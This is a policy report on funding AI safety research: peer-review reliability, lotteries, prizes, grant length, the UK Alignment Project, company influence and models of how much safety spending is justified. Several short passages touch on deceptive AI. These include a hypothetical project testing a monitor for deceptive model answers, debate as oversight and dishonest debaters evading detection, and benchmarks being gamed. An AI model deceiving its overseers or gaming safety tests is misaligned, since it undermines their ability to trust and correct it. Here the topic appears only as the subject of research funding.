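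*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) gets around the lack of data on rejections by using ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for papers it rejects. Among 10,625 rejected papers, those with higher average scores later attracted more citations than papers drawn at random. That is mildly encouraging for AI research, but a finished paper is easier to judge than a research plan. Citations are also a poor measure of a paper's value to safety, since a paper that makes models more capable may attract far more of them than one that shows a safety method doesn't work.

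The evidence supports using reviewers to remove weak proposals. It gives much less support to ranking the good ones.

### Why a low success rate makes small differences decisive

If one proposal is better than another by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and each reviewer's score is typically off by a point, then with three reviewers per proposal the worse one gets the higher average about 40 per cent of the time. This mistake matters little if both proposals are far above or far below the funding line. But when a fund can support only a few of its applicants, the line falls among the strong proposals, and a difference of 0.2 points can decide which ones are funded.

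*Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) calculates the share of funded proposals that are not among the best by true quality, assuming that each score is the proposal's true quality plus random error. The share is about 40 per cent for the NIH, which funded 18 per cent of applications and used about three reviewers for each. It is 75 per cent in the worst case examined, with 5 per cent of proposals funded, two reviewers for each and poor agreement between reviewers.

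The Alignment Project funded at most 7.5 per cent of its applicants. If its reviewers were as reliable as the NIH's, the same formula implies that about half of the winners were not among the true top 7.5 per cent. Using six reviewers per proposal instead of three would cut that to about 38 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, because AISI has not published its reviewers' reliability and its two-stage procedure differs from the model. The formula also assumes that reviewers are measuring the right thing, which makes the figures optimistic. But most of the wrongly chosen proposals would fall just short of the top 7.5 per cent rather than be bad research.

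In real competitions, too, the outcome can depend on which reviewers are chosen. Wang reports that researchers used a computer to redraw the reviewers for 2,705 Australian grant applications. Of the 620 winners, 59 per cent lost in some of the redraws, and only 9 per cent of all applications won every time.

### Panels, managers, lotteries and prizes

A panel usually reads the reviewers' reports, discusses the proposals and agrees on a ranking. The discussion is expensive and may not improve consistency. In a Finnish experiment, two panels assessed the same proposals, and their scores agreed no more closely after discussion than the averages of their members' earlier scores did. One advantage for a public body is that a panel prevents any individual from handing out the money alone.

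Programme managers can back ideas that divide reviewers, and can redirect or stop a project later. DARPA and ARPA-E in the US and ARIA in the UK hire specialists for a few years and let them build a portfolio of projects. At ARPA-E, which funds energy research, managers favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and Wang cites a study that found no significant drop in short-term performance. Similarly, the NIH funded about 1 per cent of its grants despite scores that would normally have ruled them out, and these did better than their scores predicted. ARIA has existed only since 2023, so it is too early to judge its record.

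A "golden ticket" gives each reviewer a little of this freedom by letting them approve one proposal that the others would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used such a vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Wang tested this idea on the rejected ICLR papers by picking those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. These papers were later cited about as often as a random draw, while the papers with the best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher. One reviewer's enthusiasm therefore seems to add little information. This counts only partly against letting programme managers choose, because they study a field for years and stay involved with the projects they select.

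The larger worry in AI safety is that a manager belongs to one of the field's camps. If a manager who dislikes theory controls the only public fund, theorists get nothing from it until the manager leaves. Two or three managers with smaller budgets and openly different views would reduce that risk.

**Lotteries** choose at random among good proposals, on the premise that reviewers can't tell which are better. *Research Funding* argues for such a system based on the weak link between scores and output in the NIH data. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has expert reviewers set a quality threshold and then awards its small grants at random among the proposals above it. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries more sparingly, for junior fellowship proposals near the funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*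 (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, funding those whose range lies clearly above the line, rejecting those clearly below it and drawing lots among the rest.

The results of the British Academy's grant lottery mostly concern who applies and who wins. The Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported that winners were more varied in ethnicity and institution. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that after four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and rejected applicants took the news better. In New Zealand, applicants to a health research lottery favoured the draw by about two to one. These results don't show whether lotteries lead to better research.

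Lotteries may also limit wasted effort. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) models how much work applicants put into proposals. In its three-tier lottery, the waste per funded proposal depends on how many proposals qualify for the draw. If the budget is small enough compared with the pool, this waste does not rise when the funder can afford fewer proposals.

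A safety funder's strongest reason to draw lots is probably to learn from a fair comparison between funded and unfunded applicants. AISI's 41 unsuccessful finalists are a flawed comparison group because a panel judged them weaker. If AISI had funded the best 30 finalists and drawn the other 30 winners at random from the remaining 71, only luck would have separated those 30 winners from the 41 losers, though the groups would still be small.

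**Payment after results** lets the funder judge research once it is finished. Li (2015), in *How Effective is Peer Review?*, calls such rewards "pull" mechanisms and contrasts them with "push" mechanisms, such as grants and tax credits. Rewards encourage people to pursue the projects with the most potential, and the government doesn't have to pick winners in advance. Li's main example is the patent, but patents make results expensive to use and encourage only research that will sell. A public prize for a published result would avoid both problems.

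A prize would suit some theory well, because a mathematician can check a finished proof with much more confidence than a plan to find one. The funder could offer it for either a proof or a disproof of a stated claim about debate. But the prize has to be large. If the work costs each team £101,000 and one team in four succeeds, a team breaks even on average only if the prize is at least £404,000. Each team also has to pay salaries throughout with no guarantee of recovering the money, so a charity with two researchers could hardly enter without a grant. An unexpected discovery outside the prize question would earn nothing.

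### The tax credit as a way of not choosing

A tax credit avoids this judgement, because HMRC does not compare one company's research with another's. This is attractive, since half of a competitive fund's choices could be wrong. An unfashionable idea gets the same rate as a popular one, and a newcomer doesn't need a publication list. A company can also work out in advance roughly how much it will get.

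The drawback of a tax credit is that it covers the same share of qualifying costs for poor research as for good. The company or its backers must cover the other 73 per cent, which filters out some bad projects, but investors choose projects by what they expect to sell. For research without a market, the hardest decision, which projects deserve funding, is left to whoever supplies the rest of the money.

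### Measuring results, and how groups can game the measures

A funder can evaluate a finished project by several measures, but each stops being useful once grantees know that their next grant depends on it.

| Measure | What it can show | How a group could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed milestones | The group did the agreed work. | It promises results that it already has. |
| Replication | The result was not an accident or a mistake. | It asks friends to repeat the easiest experiment. |
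| Use by developers or regulators | Somebody outside the project acted on the result. | It collects polite letters, or counts a meeting as use. |
| Reduction of a named failure | A particular fault became rarer. | It trains the model on the test, or picks a fault that was disappearing anyway. |

Milestones are easy to check, but they favour a team that promises to write up a simple case over one that attempts something hard. Replication is more convincing, but few grants pay for it. A funder could set aside perhaps 5 per cent of its budget for replication and choose the replicators itself.

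Use is the measure closest to what a funder wants, though it may take years to appear and can go unreported. Developers also have reasons to adopt some results and ignore others. A method that makes their product more reliable will probably spread faster than a finding that they should delay a launch. A funder that relies on use alone would therefore slowly steer its researchers towards work that companies like.

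A measured reduction in a named failure can be misleading, even though having a number makes it look like the most scientific evidence. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) with the general capabilities of dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose closely in line with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety.

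A grant recipient could overstate a project's contribution without any dishonesty. Suppose a lab starts with a model that scores 60 on a safety benchmark, spends a year on a new training method, and reports a score of 75. If the lab switched to a newer model halfway through, and that model scores 72 without the method, the project contributed only three of the 15 points.

A funder should require a comparison on the same model, with and without the method, and keep part of the test secret until the end. *Safetywashing* also proposes defining safety research by goals that can be separated from general capability. This separation is sensible for deciding on grants, because the state doesn't need to pay for an improvement that developers will make anyway. It may be too strict for some other purposes. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes in a hospital, the hospital is safer whatever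 the cause. The models in the paper's comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so a funder should repeat it on current models before trusting any particular benchmark.

### AI-written proposals and automated research

AI makes it easy to write a competent proposal, and the first effect on funders is that they receive many more applications. In July 2025, the NIH announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any one researcher, after some had submitted over 40 in a single round. It also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written.

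More applications for the same money mean more errors. If the Alignment Project had received 1,600 applications instead of 800 for its 60 grants, the share of wrongly chosen winners would have been about 57 per cent instead of 50, according to the formula from Bartoš and Martinková. That assumes reviewers stay as careful as before, though they would have twice as much to read.

Polished writing used to be weak evidence that applicants understood the problem and had spent time on it, but now it is hardly evidence at all. AISI's first stage depended on about 1,200 words per applicant, which a language model can produce in a minute. A ban on using language models is hard to enforce and would hurt researchers who write English as a second language. A short interview, a preliminary result or a question about why an earlier attempt failed would give a funder better evidence, though reviewers would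 have to spend more time. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured review forms to improve reliability too, but only a little.

Automated research raises a harder problem, because the results may be machine-made as well. In 2025, with the organisers' knowledge, the Japanese company Sakana AI sent an ICLR workshop three papers that its system had written. One scored well enough to be accepted, but Sakana withdrew it as agreed. That paper reported a negative result, and Sakana's staff thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Workshops have a fairly low bar, and one paper is little evidence, but it shows that reviewers may not notice when a machine has written a paper.

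If a lab can produce 50 such papers a month, counting papers becomes pointless, and the bottleneck is checking them. A funder should then pay for fewer results with better checks. Theory may be easier to check than experiments, because software can verify a proof written in a formal language, although a person still has to decide whether the theorem applies to real AI systems. To check an experiment, someone has to run it again. Negative results need particular care, since an automated system can apply a method badly, report that the method fails, and discourage others from pursuing a good idea.

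### A scorecard for two projects

A funder can fund only one of two six-month projects. The two mathematicians want £101,000 for their proof about computing power in debate. The example lab wants £200,000 to test whether a monitor built for one model can detect deceptive answers in others, and will publish the method and the results. Three reviewers score each project from 0 to 5 on every question, and the table shows their average scores, which are invented for this example.

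| Question | Weight | Debate proof | Monitor experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it succeeds, who would act differently? | 25 | 3 | 4 |
| Would a negative result also change what people do? | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Can an outsider check the result? | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Can this team finish in six months? | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| Would the work go undone without this grant? | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total out of 100** | | **79** | **70** |

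The lab loses points on the last question because it has other sources of money. It hopes to sell a monitor, so investors may be interested, and it can claim a tax credit of up to £53,940 on the project.

The proof's nine-point lead could be due to chance. If individual reviewers' totals typically vary by 12 points, the gap between two averages of three reviewers will vary by about 10 points by chance alone. A different choice of weights could also reverse the order. The funder could reasonably treat the two as tied and draw lots, or choose the proof because it costs half as much, but it shouldn't tell the lab that its project was worse.

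Suppose the funder finds money for both projects. Before they start, it agrees with each team on what it will check at the end, including which models the lab must use. The results might look like this.

| Check | Debate proof | Monitor experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | The team writes up the two-round case in month three. | The lab tests three new models by month five. |
| Independent check | Two outside mathematicians confirm the proof. | A second lab reruns the test on one model and gets a similar result. |
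| Named failure | The honest side loses once its opponent has twice the computing power. | The monitor catches 57 of 100 hidden deceptive answers. A simple monitor that reads only the text catches 60. |
| Use after two years | One developer has dropped a planned debate scheme. | Not yet known |

Both projects had disappointing results, but both were worth funding. The proof changed a developer's plans. The experiment found no sign that the lab's monitor beats a cheaper one on unfamiliar models, though with only 100 answers, a difference of three in either direction could be due to chance. The lab might have reported a success if it had been free to choose easier models after seeing the results. The funder should leave the last box empty instead of entering a zero, and ask again a year later.

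## Living on project grants: continuity and independence

A project grant ends on a fixed date, whether or not the research is finished. A group that depends on such grants has to keep replacing them, and the next funder may have reasons to prefer some findings to others.

### What short grants do to a small group

The two mathematicians studying debate would have £101,000 for six months, so they could offer a new colleague a six-month job at most. Someone who has to give three months' notice or needs a visa would probably turn it down. Anyone who accepted would have to start looking for other work about halfway through. UK employees gain a right to redundancy pay after two years, even on a run of short contracts, and DSIT's grants don't cover it. A charity with little money therefore has a reason to let people go before they reach two years, which is about when they become most useful.

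Gaps between grants are expensive for the charity, which spends about £13,300 a month on salaries and £4,300 on overheads. If the next grant starts three months late, keeping both people costs about £53,000, over half the grant's value. If the charity uses AISI's flat rate for overheads, it must also find £10,000 during each grant.

Suppose the charity has an 80 per cent chance of replacing each grant on time. To last three years on six-month grants, it needs five replacements, and the chance of getting all five on time is 33 per cent. On one-year grants, it needs two, and the chance of getting both on time is 64 per cent.

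Six-month grants also limit what the mathematicians can work on. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI reported that a dishonest debater could avoid being caught by making an argument so tangled that its opponent couldn't point to the flaw. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a partial answer in 2025. Irving worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI during those years, so he did not need a new grant every six months. Two people living on six-month grants would have had to split the question into pieces that each looked finished on time, and they might well have picked an easier question.

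### How much of the year goes on applications

The estimate below uses the Alignment Project's first-round success rates, 7.5 per cent overall and 59 per cent for shortlisted applicants. As before, each mathematician spends one week on every expression of interest and two weeks on every full proposal. Winning one grant takes an average of about 13.3 expressions of interest and 1.7 full proposals, or 16.7 weeks of work for each mathematician. The table assumes 46 working weeks a year and one grant at a time. The right-hand column assumes a much higher overall success rate but the same rate for shortlisted applicants.

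| Length of each grant | Share of the year spent applying if 7.5% of applications succeed | Share if 25% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 73% | 32% |
| One year | 36% | 16% |
| Two years | 18% | 8% |
| Five years | 7% | 3% |

Nobody could live on six-month grants at the first round's success rate, because the mathematicians would need about 27 suitable calls a year and the whole field doesn't have that many. If they could adapt an earlier expression of interest in two days, the share for six-month grants would fall from 73 to about 40 per cent. A strong team would also have better than average odds. But if the mathematicians find only four suitable calls in a year, they have a 27 per cent chance of winning at least one grant at the lower success rate and a 68 per cent chance at the higher one.

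The mathematicians' assumption of 30 days per application, across two stages, is reasonable. Danielle Herbert, Adrian Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed Australian health researchers and found that a proposal took an average of 34 working days. About a fifth of the Australian proposals won funding, and the 3,727 proposals in that round took roughly 550 years of working time. Australian health grants generally lasted several years, though, so each successful proposal funded much more research than under the mathematicians' assumptions.

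UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, has acknowledged that some of its calls attract too many applications and have low success rates. From October 2026, it is introducing larger and longer investments for research on government priorities, trials in which staff reject weak applications early, and limits on applications that it will work out with research organisations. It aims to halve processing times by 2031. Longer awards would save winners a lot of time, but a charity with two researchers may find them harder to win. Such a charity also has no research office to represent it when UKRI decides how to limit applications.

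### Funding people instead of projects

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines the effects of funding a scientist rather than a project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, appointed biomedical scientists for five years, let them change direction and was fairly forgiving at the first renewal. When it did not renew an appointment, it phased out the funding gradually. Project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had shorter review cycles and deliverables fixed in advance, and scientists found them hard to renew after a failure.

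The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to prizewinners whose records most resembled those of the HHMI group. HHMI's scientists published an estimated 39 per cent more papers than they would have without the appointment, and an estimated 96 per cent more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published an estimated 35 per cent more papers that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Their research subjects also changed more than those of the comparison group.

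This fits the idea that people take bigger risks when an early failure won't end their funding. The flops are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because a scientist who publishes 39 per cent more papers would have more flops even without taking bigger risks.

The main criticism is that HHMI may select scientists who would have pulled ahead on any kind of funding. It chooses carefully, and its reviewers know things that a publication list doesn't show, which may help them spot people on the edge of a breakthrough. Weighting the comparison group by past output can't remove that difference. HHMI also gives its scientists more money and considerable prestige, so the study measures the combined effect and can't show how much the tolerance of failure contributed.

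The result is still a good reason to try longer and more flexible funding for alignment theory, where risky ideas are common and most will fail. But HHMI chose among scientists with established records. A safety funder that backed people in the same way would have little evidence for judging newcomers, and might give most of its money to people who are already well known.

### Institutes and focused research organisations

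Core funding can pay for a whole institute. The Medical Research Council supports the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge largely as a single organisation and reviews it every five years. Its scientists have won about a dozen Nobel Prizes, but it is well known partly because of that success, and similarly funded institutes with dull results get less attention.

The closest example in AI safety is Resolution, which has large private core funding. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the grant into $108m that Resolution can count on and $52m that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, the grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

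Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several approaches to alignment that could all fail. Its research directors will choose what to work on and hire their own teams. It argues that researchers in one building exchange ideas much faster than separate groups that talk every six months, and that a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. It admits that it may make experienced researchers scarcer for everybody else, and that it has no plans to train people who still need a lot of mentoring. If other funders also back large organisations like this, small groups could find it harder to hire even as total funding grows. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20m for catastrophic risks so far date from 2026.

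A focused research organisation is a non-profit that builds one defined tool, dataset or method and then closes or hands over the work. It typically has a full-time team, tens of millions of dollars and about five years. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which started in 2023, develops Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check. A focused research organisation for AI safety might build and maintain a shared set of capability tests for every lab. The model suits engineering that is too large for a university group and too unprofitable for a company, but it is a poor fit for the mathematicians because they can't say in advance what they will have built after five years.

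The case for project grants is stronger than the people who live on them tend to admit. The Alignment Project used its £27m fund to back 60 projects, while the same money would support only five groups the size of the example lab for five years. Reviewers are poor at ranking good proposals, so spreading the money means that a bad choice wastes much less of it. It also gives newcomers a way into the field. AI systems change so quickly that a five-year award could outlast the question it was meant to answer. Officials can also explain a specific project to Parliament more easily than a general confidence in six talented people. Project grants may be all that academics with permanent university posts need, but they cause problems for groups with no other source of salaries.

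### The second round that did not open

On 19 February 2026, after AISI had chosen its first 60 projects, the UK government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. In March, AISI was still telling researchers in *Our priority research areas* to expect applications to reopen in the summer. By August, AISI was saying on the fund's home page that a similar programme in 2026 was "unlikely", though it expected to run more academic grant programmes. It does not seem to have opened a new round since.

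AISI gave no reason in the notice. Members of the team that ran the fund, including AISI's chief scientist, Irving, left in 2026 to found Resolution. The two events may be related, but neither organisation has said so.

The timing was awkward for anyone who believed the February announcement. A six-month project that started in March would have finished in September, when its team hoped to apply for the next stage. Teams that AISI had rejected could have spent the spring revising their proposals. A charity that kept a researcher on from March to August to be ready for the new round would have spent about £40,000, at the average salary in the mathematicians' budget. A funder unsure of its next round could spare people this by announcing only the date of its decision.

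### Budgets and cancelled grants

A signed grant is safer than an announced funding round, but governments can cancel signed grants too. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation ended more than 1,500 grants early, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched its priorities. The White House then proposed cutting the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, though Congress refused most of the cut.

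The uncertainty continued into 2026. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional hearing in July that federal research funding would fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked about nearly $1bn of National Science Foundation grants that were being held up, he said he didn't know the details. They also questioned a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. Thousands of scientists have objected to the rule. Kratsios defended it as a way to get bolder research and said that awards would still depend on merit.

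The $5bn in the headline is for using AI in science, and agencies such as the National Science Foundation and NASA will have to pay for it from their own budgets. An American safety group might have a better chance of funding if it presents its work as a tool for scientists. Funders can also change what people study in this way, without telling anyone to stop.

In the UK, research counts as capital spending, which the government is cutting to help pay for defence. Coe explains that departments already had to save 1 per cent of their capital budgets over four years, and that the October 2026 Budget cut them by another 1 per cent in each of the three years from 2027–28. BIST, the department that took over DSIT's research budget, has a capital budget of about £62bn over the four years, so the two cuts cost it roughly £1bn. Most of its capital budget goes to UKRI. Where the cuts will fall may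 not be clear until next year's spending review. UKRI also has to concentrate £1bn on "big bets" in priority regions and industries, and the science minister has praised "fewer, longer awards".

AISI did much better in the same Budget. The government promised it an extra £120m, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is unclear how much of that will reach outside researchers. A safety group that applies to AISI may have better prospects in 2027 than one that relies on UKRI, but it would depend on a single institute that has already dropped one planned funding round.

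### When a government changes its priorities

In February 2025, the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said AISI would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on freedom of speech. Three weeks later, the government presented the new Challenge Fund as a way to strengthen the country's defences and build enough public trust for businesses to adopt AI. AISI asked for proposals that fit its remit and particularly welcomed those in its priority areas.

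AISI's new name changed less than some researchers feared, though groups studying how chatbots shape political debate had more reason to worry. The Challenge Fund still supported research on failures in hospitals, financial markets and power grids, as the earlier grants had. AISI had not given up on alignment either, since it launched the Alignment Project five months after the change.

By the end of November 2026, the government's emphasis had moved again. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* commits him to putting AI safety at the top of the agenda when the UK leads the G20 in 2027. That ought to help researchers who work on control and oversight, but the presidency lasts only a year, so they can't plan five years of work around it.

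In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and receives about $10m a year, an eighth of the budget of the UK's AISI, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Core funding doesn't protect an institute from this kind of pressure. In 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, received £100m of public money to cover five years. The following July, Kyle told it to concentrate on defence and national security and warned that its longer-term funding could be at risk. Its chief executive announced her resignation two months later. A minister can redirect an institute more easily than 60 small projects, because the institute has one budget and one board, while each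 project has its own grant agreement.

### When a company pays for research on its own products

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6m, about a fifth of the £27m. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that this money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of proposals AISI can fund. It also argues that independent teams should test assumptions that don't suit any one company's plans, including ideas that would matter if today's main methods stopped working.

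The claim about selection is believable for the first round. OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer its grant. The claim would be harder to make about a later round, because applicants would know from the start who was paying. Anthropic has backed the fund since its launch, and AISI's procedure let coalition members score proposals by their own criteria. AISI has not made clear which members did so.

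Medicine has much better evidence than AI safety on how company money affects research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices. Company-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual signs of careless research did not explain the difference. However, drug companies often help design the trials they sponsor, so a company's contribution to a pooled fund should do less harm than these figures suggest.

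A company can have more influence through access than through money. Even with a government grant and no company money, the example lab needs an account with the developer to test a commercial model for dangerous capabilities. The developer can close that account, and some safety tests look much like the misuse that its terms of service forbid. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the fear of losing accounts or being sued was discouraging independent tests, and asked developers to promise not to punish researchers who acted in good faith.

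AISI also seems to depend on the companies' goodwill for much of its access to leading models. It advertises this priority access when it recruits staff, and Burnham has asked the companies to cooperate with it. A government funder that relies on such goodwill could be nervous about paying for research that embarrasses a developer. Mixing public and company money therefore gives less protection than it would if the two sources were independent of each other.

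Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them better access to models and stronger security. They stayed independent partly because "We might need to yell." If its research finds only obstacles to alignment, Resolution thinks it can say so more loudly as an independent organisation. It also thinks safety work inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches.

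### Publication terms and other safeguards

Researchers need the right to publish results their funder dislikes, whoever the funder is. In the late 1980s, the maker of Synthroid, a leading thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. She found that the cheaper versions worked equally well. Her contract forbade her to publish without the company's written consent, and in January 1995 she withdrew a paper that a medical journal had accepted. It appeared in 1997.

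The example lab could avoid this with a few clauses in its agreement with the developer. The developer would get 30 days to comment on a draft and could ask the lab to remove confidential information, such as details of the model's training. If the lab had found a weakness that criminals could exploit, the developer would get up to 90 days to fix it before the lab published the details, as many software security researchers already allow. After that, the lab could publish even if the developer disliked the conclusions. The agreement should also protect the lab's access to the model until the lab has finished its tests and answered any challenge to them.

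Some restrictions on publication are reasonable. Resolution will publish openly by default but will first review its work for results that could help someone do harm. The lab should have a similar review, as long as neither the developer nor the department funding the grant makes the final decision. DSIT's agreement lets grantees publish, but it also lets the department end a grant without giving a reason. A researcher with five months of salary still to come might well delay releasing an unwelcome result.

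Separate panels help at the selection stage. AISI could extend to funders the rule that kept sponsors off the scoring panel. A company that pays into the pool would then not score proposals, and would not see which ones concern its products until AISI had made its decisions. The company should also pay its whole contribution at the start, because a company that pays in instalments can threaten to stop.

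Advisers also need conflict-of-interest rules. The UK government lists Yoshua Bengio on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and his non-profit LawZero won one of the first 60 grants. The board also includes Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, and a scientist at Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that any of them influenced a decision in which they had an interest, and some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field. AISI could remove the doubt by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

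Having several funders protects a group if one of them objects to its findings. The example lab would probably close if it lost a funder that paid 70 per cent of its costs, but if that funder paid 20 per cent, the lab could cut some computing and perhaps one post. The protection is weaker when the funders have similar interests. Of the 16 backers that AISI lists for the Alignment Project, four are companies that develop or sell AI, and a fall in the value of AI companies could also leave some of the philanthropic backers with less to give. Each extra funder adds an application, a set of reports and its own idea of what the lab should study, so a lab with ten small funders may be very independent but get little research done.

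## Proposals for public money aimed at safety research

Neither the UK nor the US has a tax credit specifically for AI safety research, and their grant programmes for it are small. People who want to change that often start by asking how much spending the risk would justify.

### How much the risk might justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be built and asks what share of its income a society should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10m when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per head.

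The main version of the model uses these inputs:

- The risk is 1 per cent over ten years if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, or about 120 once Jones allows for the ten-year wait.
- Future generations count for nothing.

If *s* is the share of GDP spent each year, the remaining risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*s*). Jones calculates that one more dollar of spending is worth the same as one more dollar of consumption when *s* is 15.8 per cent. Spending that much cuts the risk to 0.67 per cent.

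| Change to the inputs | Best share of GDP, according to Jones |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

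Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he suggested spending at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310bn a year. That is about 170 times what private funders are expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

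But the 15.8 per cent does not seem to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. At Jones's figure of $56,000 for annual consumption, it would cost each person about $88,000 over ten years. It would lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10m a life. The likely reason is that the March 2025 version of the model includes ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the consumption people give up.

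Counting the cost of all ten years, with the other inputs unchanged, reduces the best share from 15.8 per cent to zero. The share rises above zero once the initial risk passes roughly 2.4 per cent, and reaches about 8 per cent at a risk of 5 per cent, which is among the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. Including one future generation, without raising the risk, makes the share about 3 per cent. Enormous spending could still be justified, but only if the risk is higher than Jones's cautious 1 per cent or if people not yet born are given some weight.

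Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large number by a different method. They find that even at the low end of experts' risk estimates, society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger. They compare a risky future with one where the spending guarantees a good outcome, so the figure is the value of complete safety, which nobody knows how to achieve.

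### Why a large sum does not justify the next grant

These models assume how effective spending is. Jones has no data showing that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk, and he says that zero spending would be best if the true effect were a fifth as large. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models computing power for safety research instead of money. In one scenario, more computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, but Gan bases the scenario on judgements about risk and does not offer it as an estimate.

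Jones's total also covers any measure that lowers the risk, not only research. He compares it with Covid-19, when the US gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, mostly through shutdowns. Slowing AI development might use up much of a similar budget without funding any grants.

An official also needs to know what another £10m would add, and cannot tell that from a national total. Suppose a country spends £40m a year on 200 capable safety researchers. If it doubles the budget but can find only 20 more such people in the first year, most of the new money will go on higher pay, computing or weaker projects.

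The same reasoning supports small grants even when the model's optimal level of spending is zero. In Jones's formula, the first million dollars are hardly more useful than the billionth, which is unlikely to be true of research. A proof that costs £101,000 and saves five labs from running expensive experiments is worth funding, whatever share of GDP should go to safety research.

### A 25 per cent credit for developers

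*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from 2025 by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for research in eight areas: security against attacks, alignment, robustness, transparency (including interpretability), governance, privacy, fairness, and how people and AI work together.

To qualify for the tax credit, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish the findings with sensitive details removed, and have a public policy on how it assesses and handles dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

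Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, illustrates the group's formula with a hypothetical developer, Matrix, which has $1bn of income and spends $40m on qualifying research. Haykel treats a quarter of that spending, $10m, as income on which Matrix pays no tax. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, this saves Matrix $2.1m, or about 5 per cent of the research cost. A true credit would take the full $10m off the tax bill, so Congress would have to decide which it meant. For loss-making developers, Haykel suggests a credit that they could receive in cash or sell.

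The condition that spending exceed the previous year's creates another problem. If Matrix spent $39m last year, spending $1m more earns it a credit on the whole $40m. With a true credit, the government pays $10m for $1m of additional research. A developer that spends $40m every year gets nothing, while one that alternates between $20m and $40m gets the credit every second year. Paying 25 per cent of the increase alone would cost $250,000 in Matrix's case and avoid the sudden jump in the credit, though a steady spender would still get nothing. In a fast-growing industry, many developers would also meet the condition without changing their plans.

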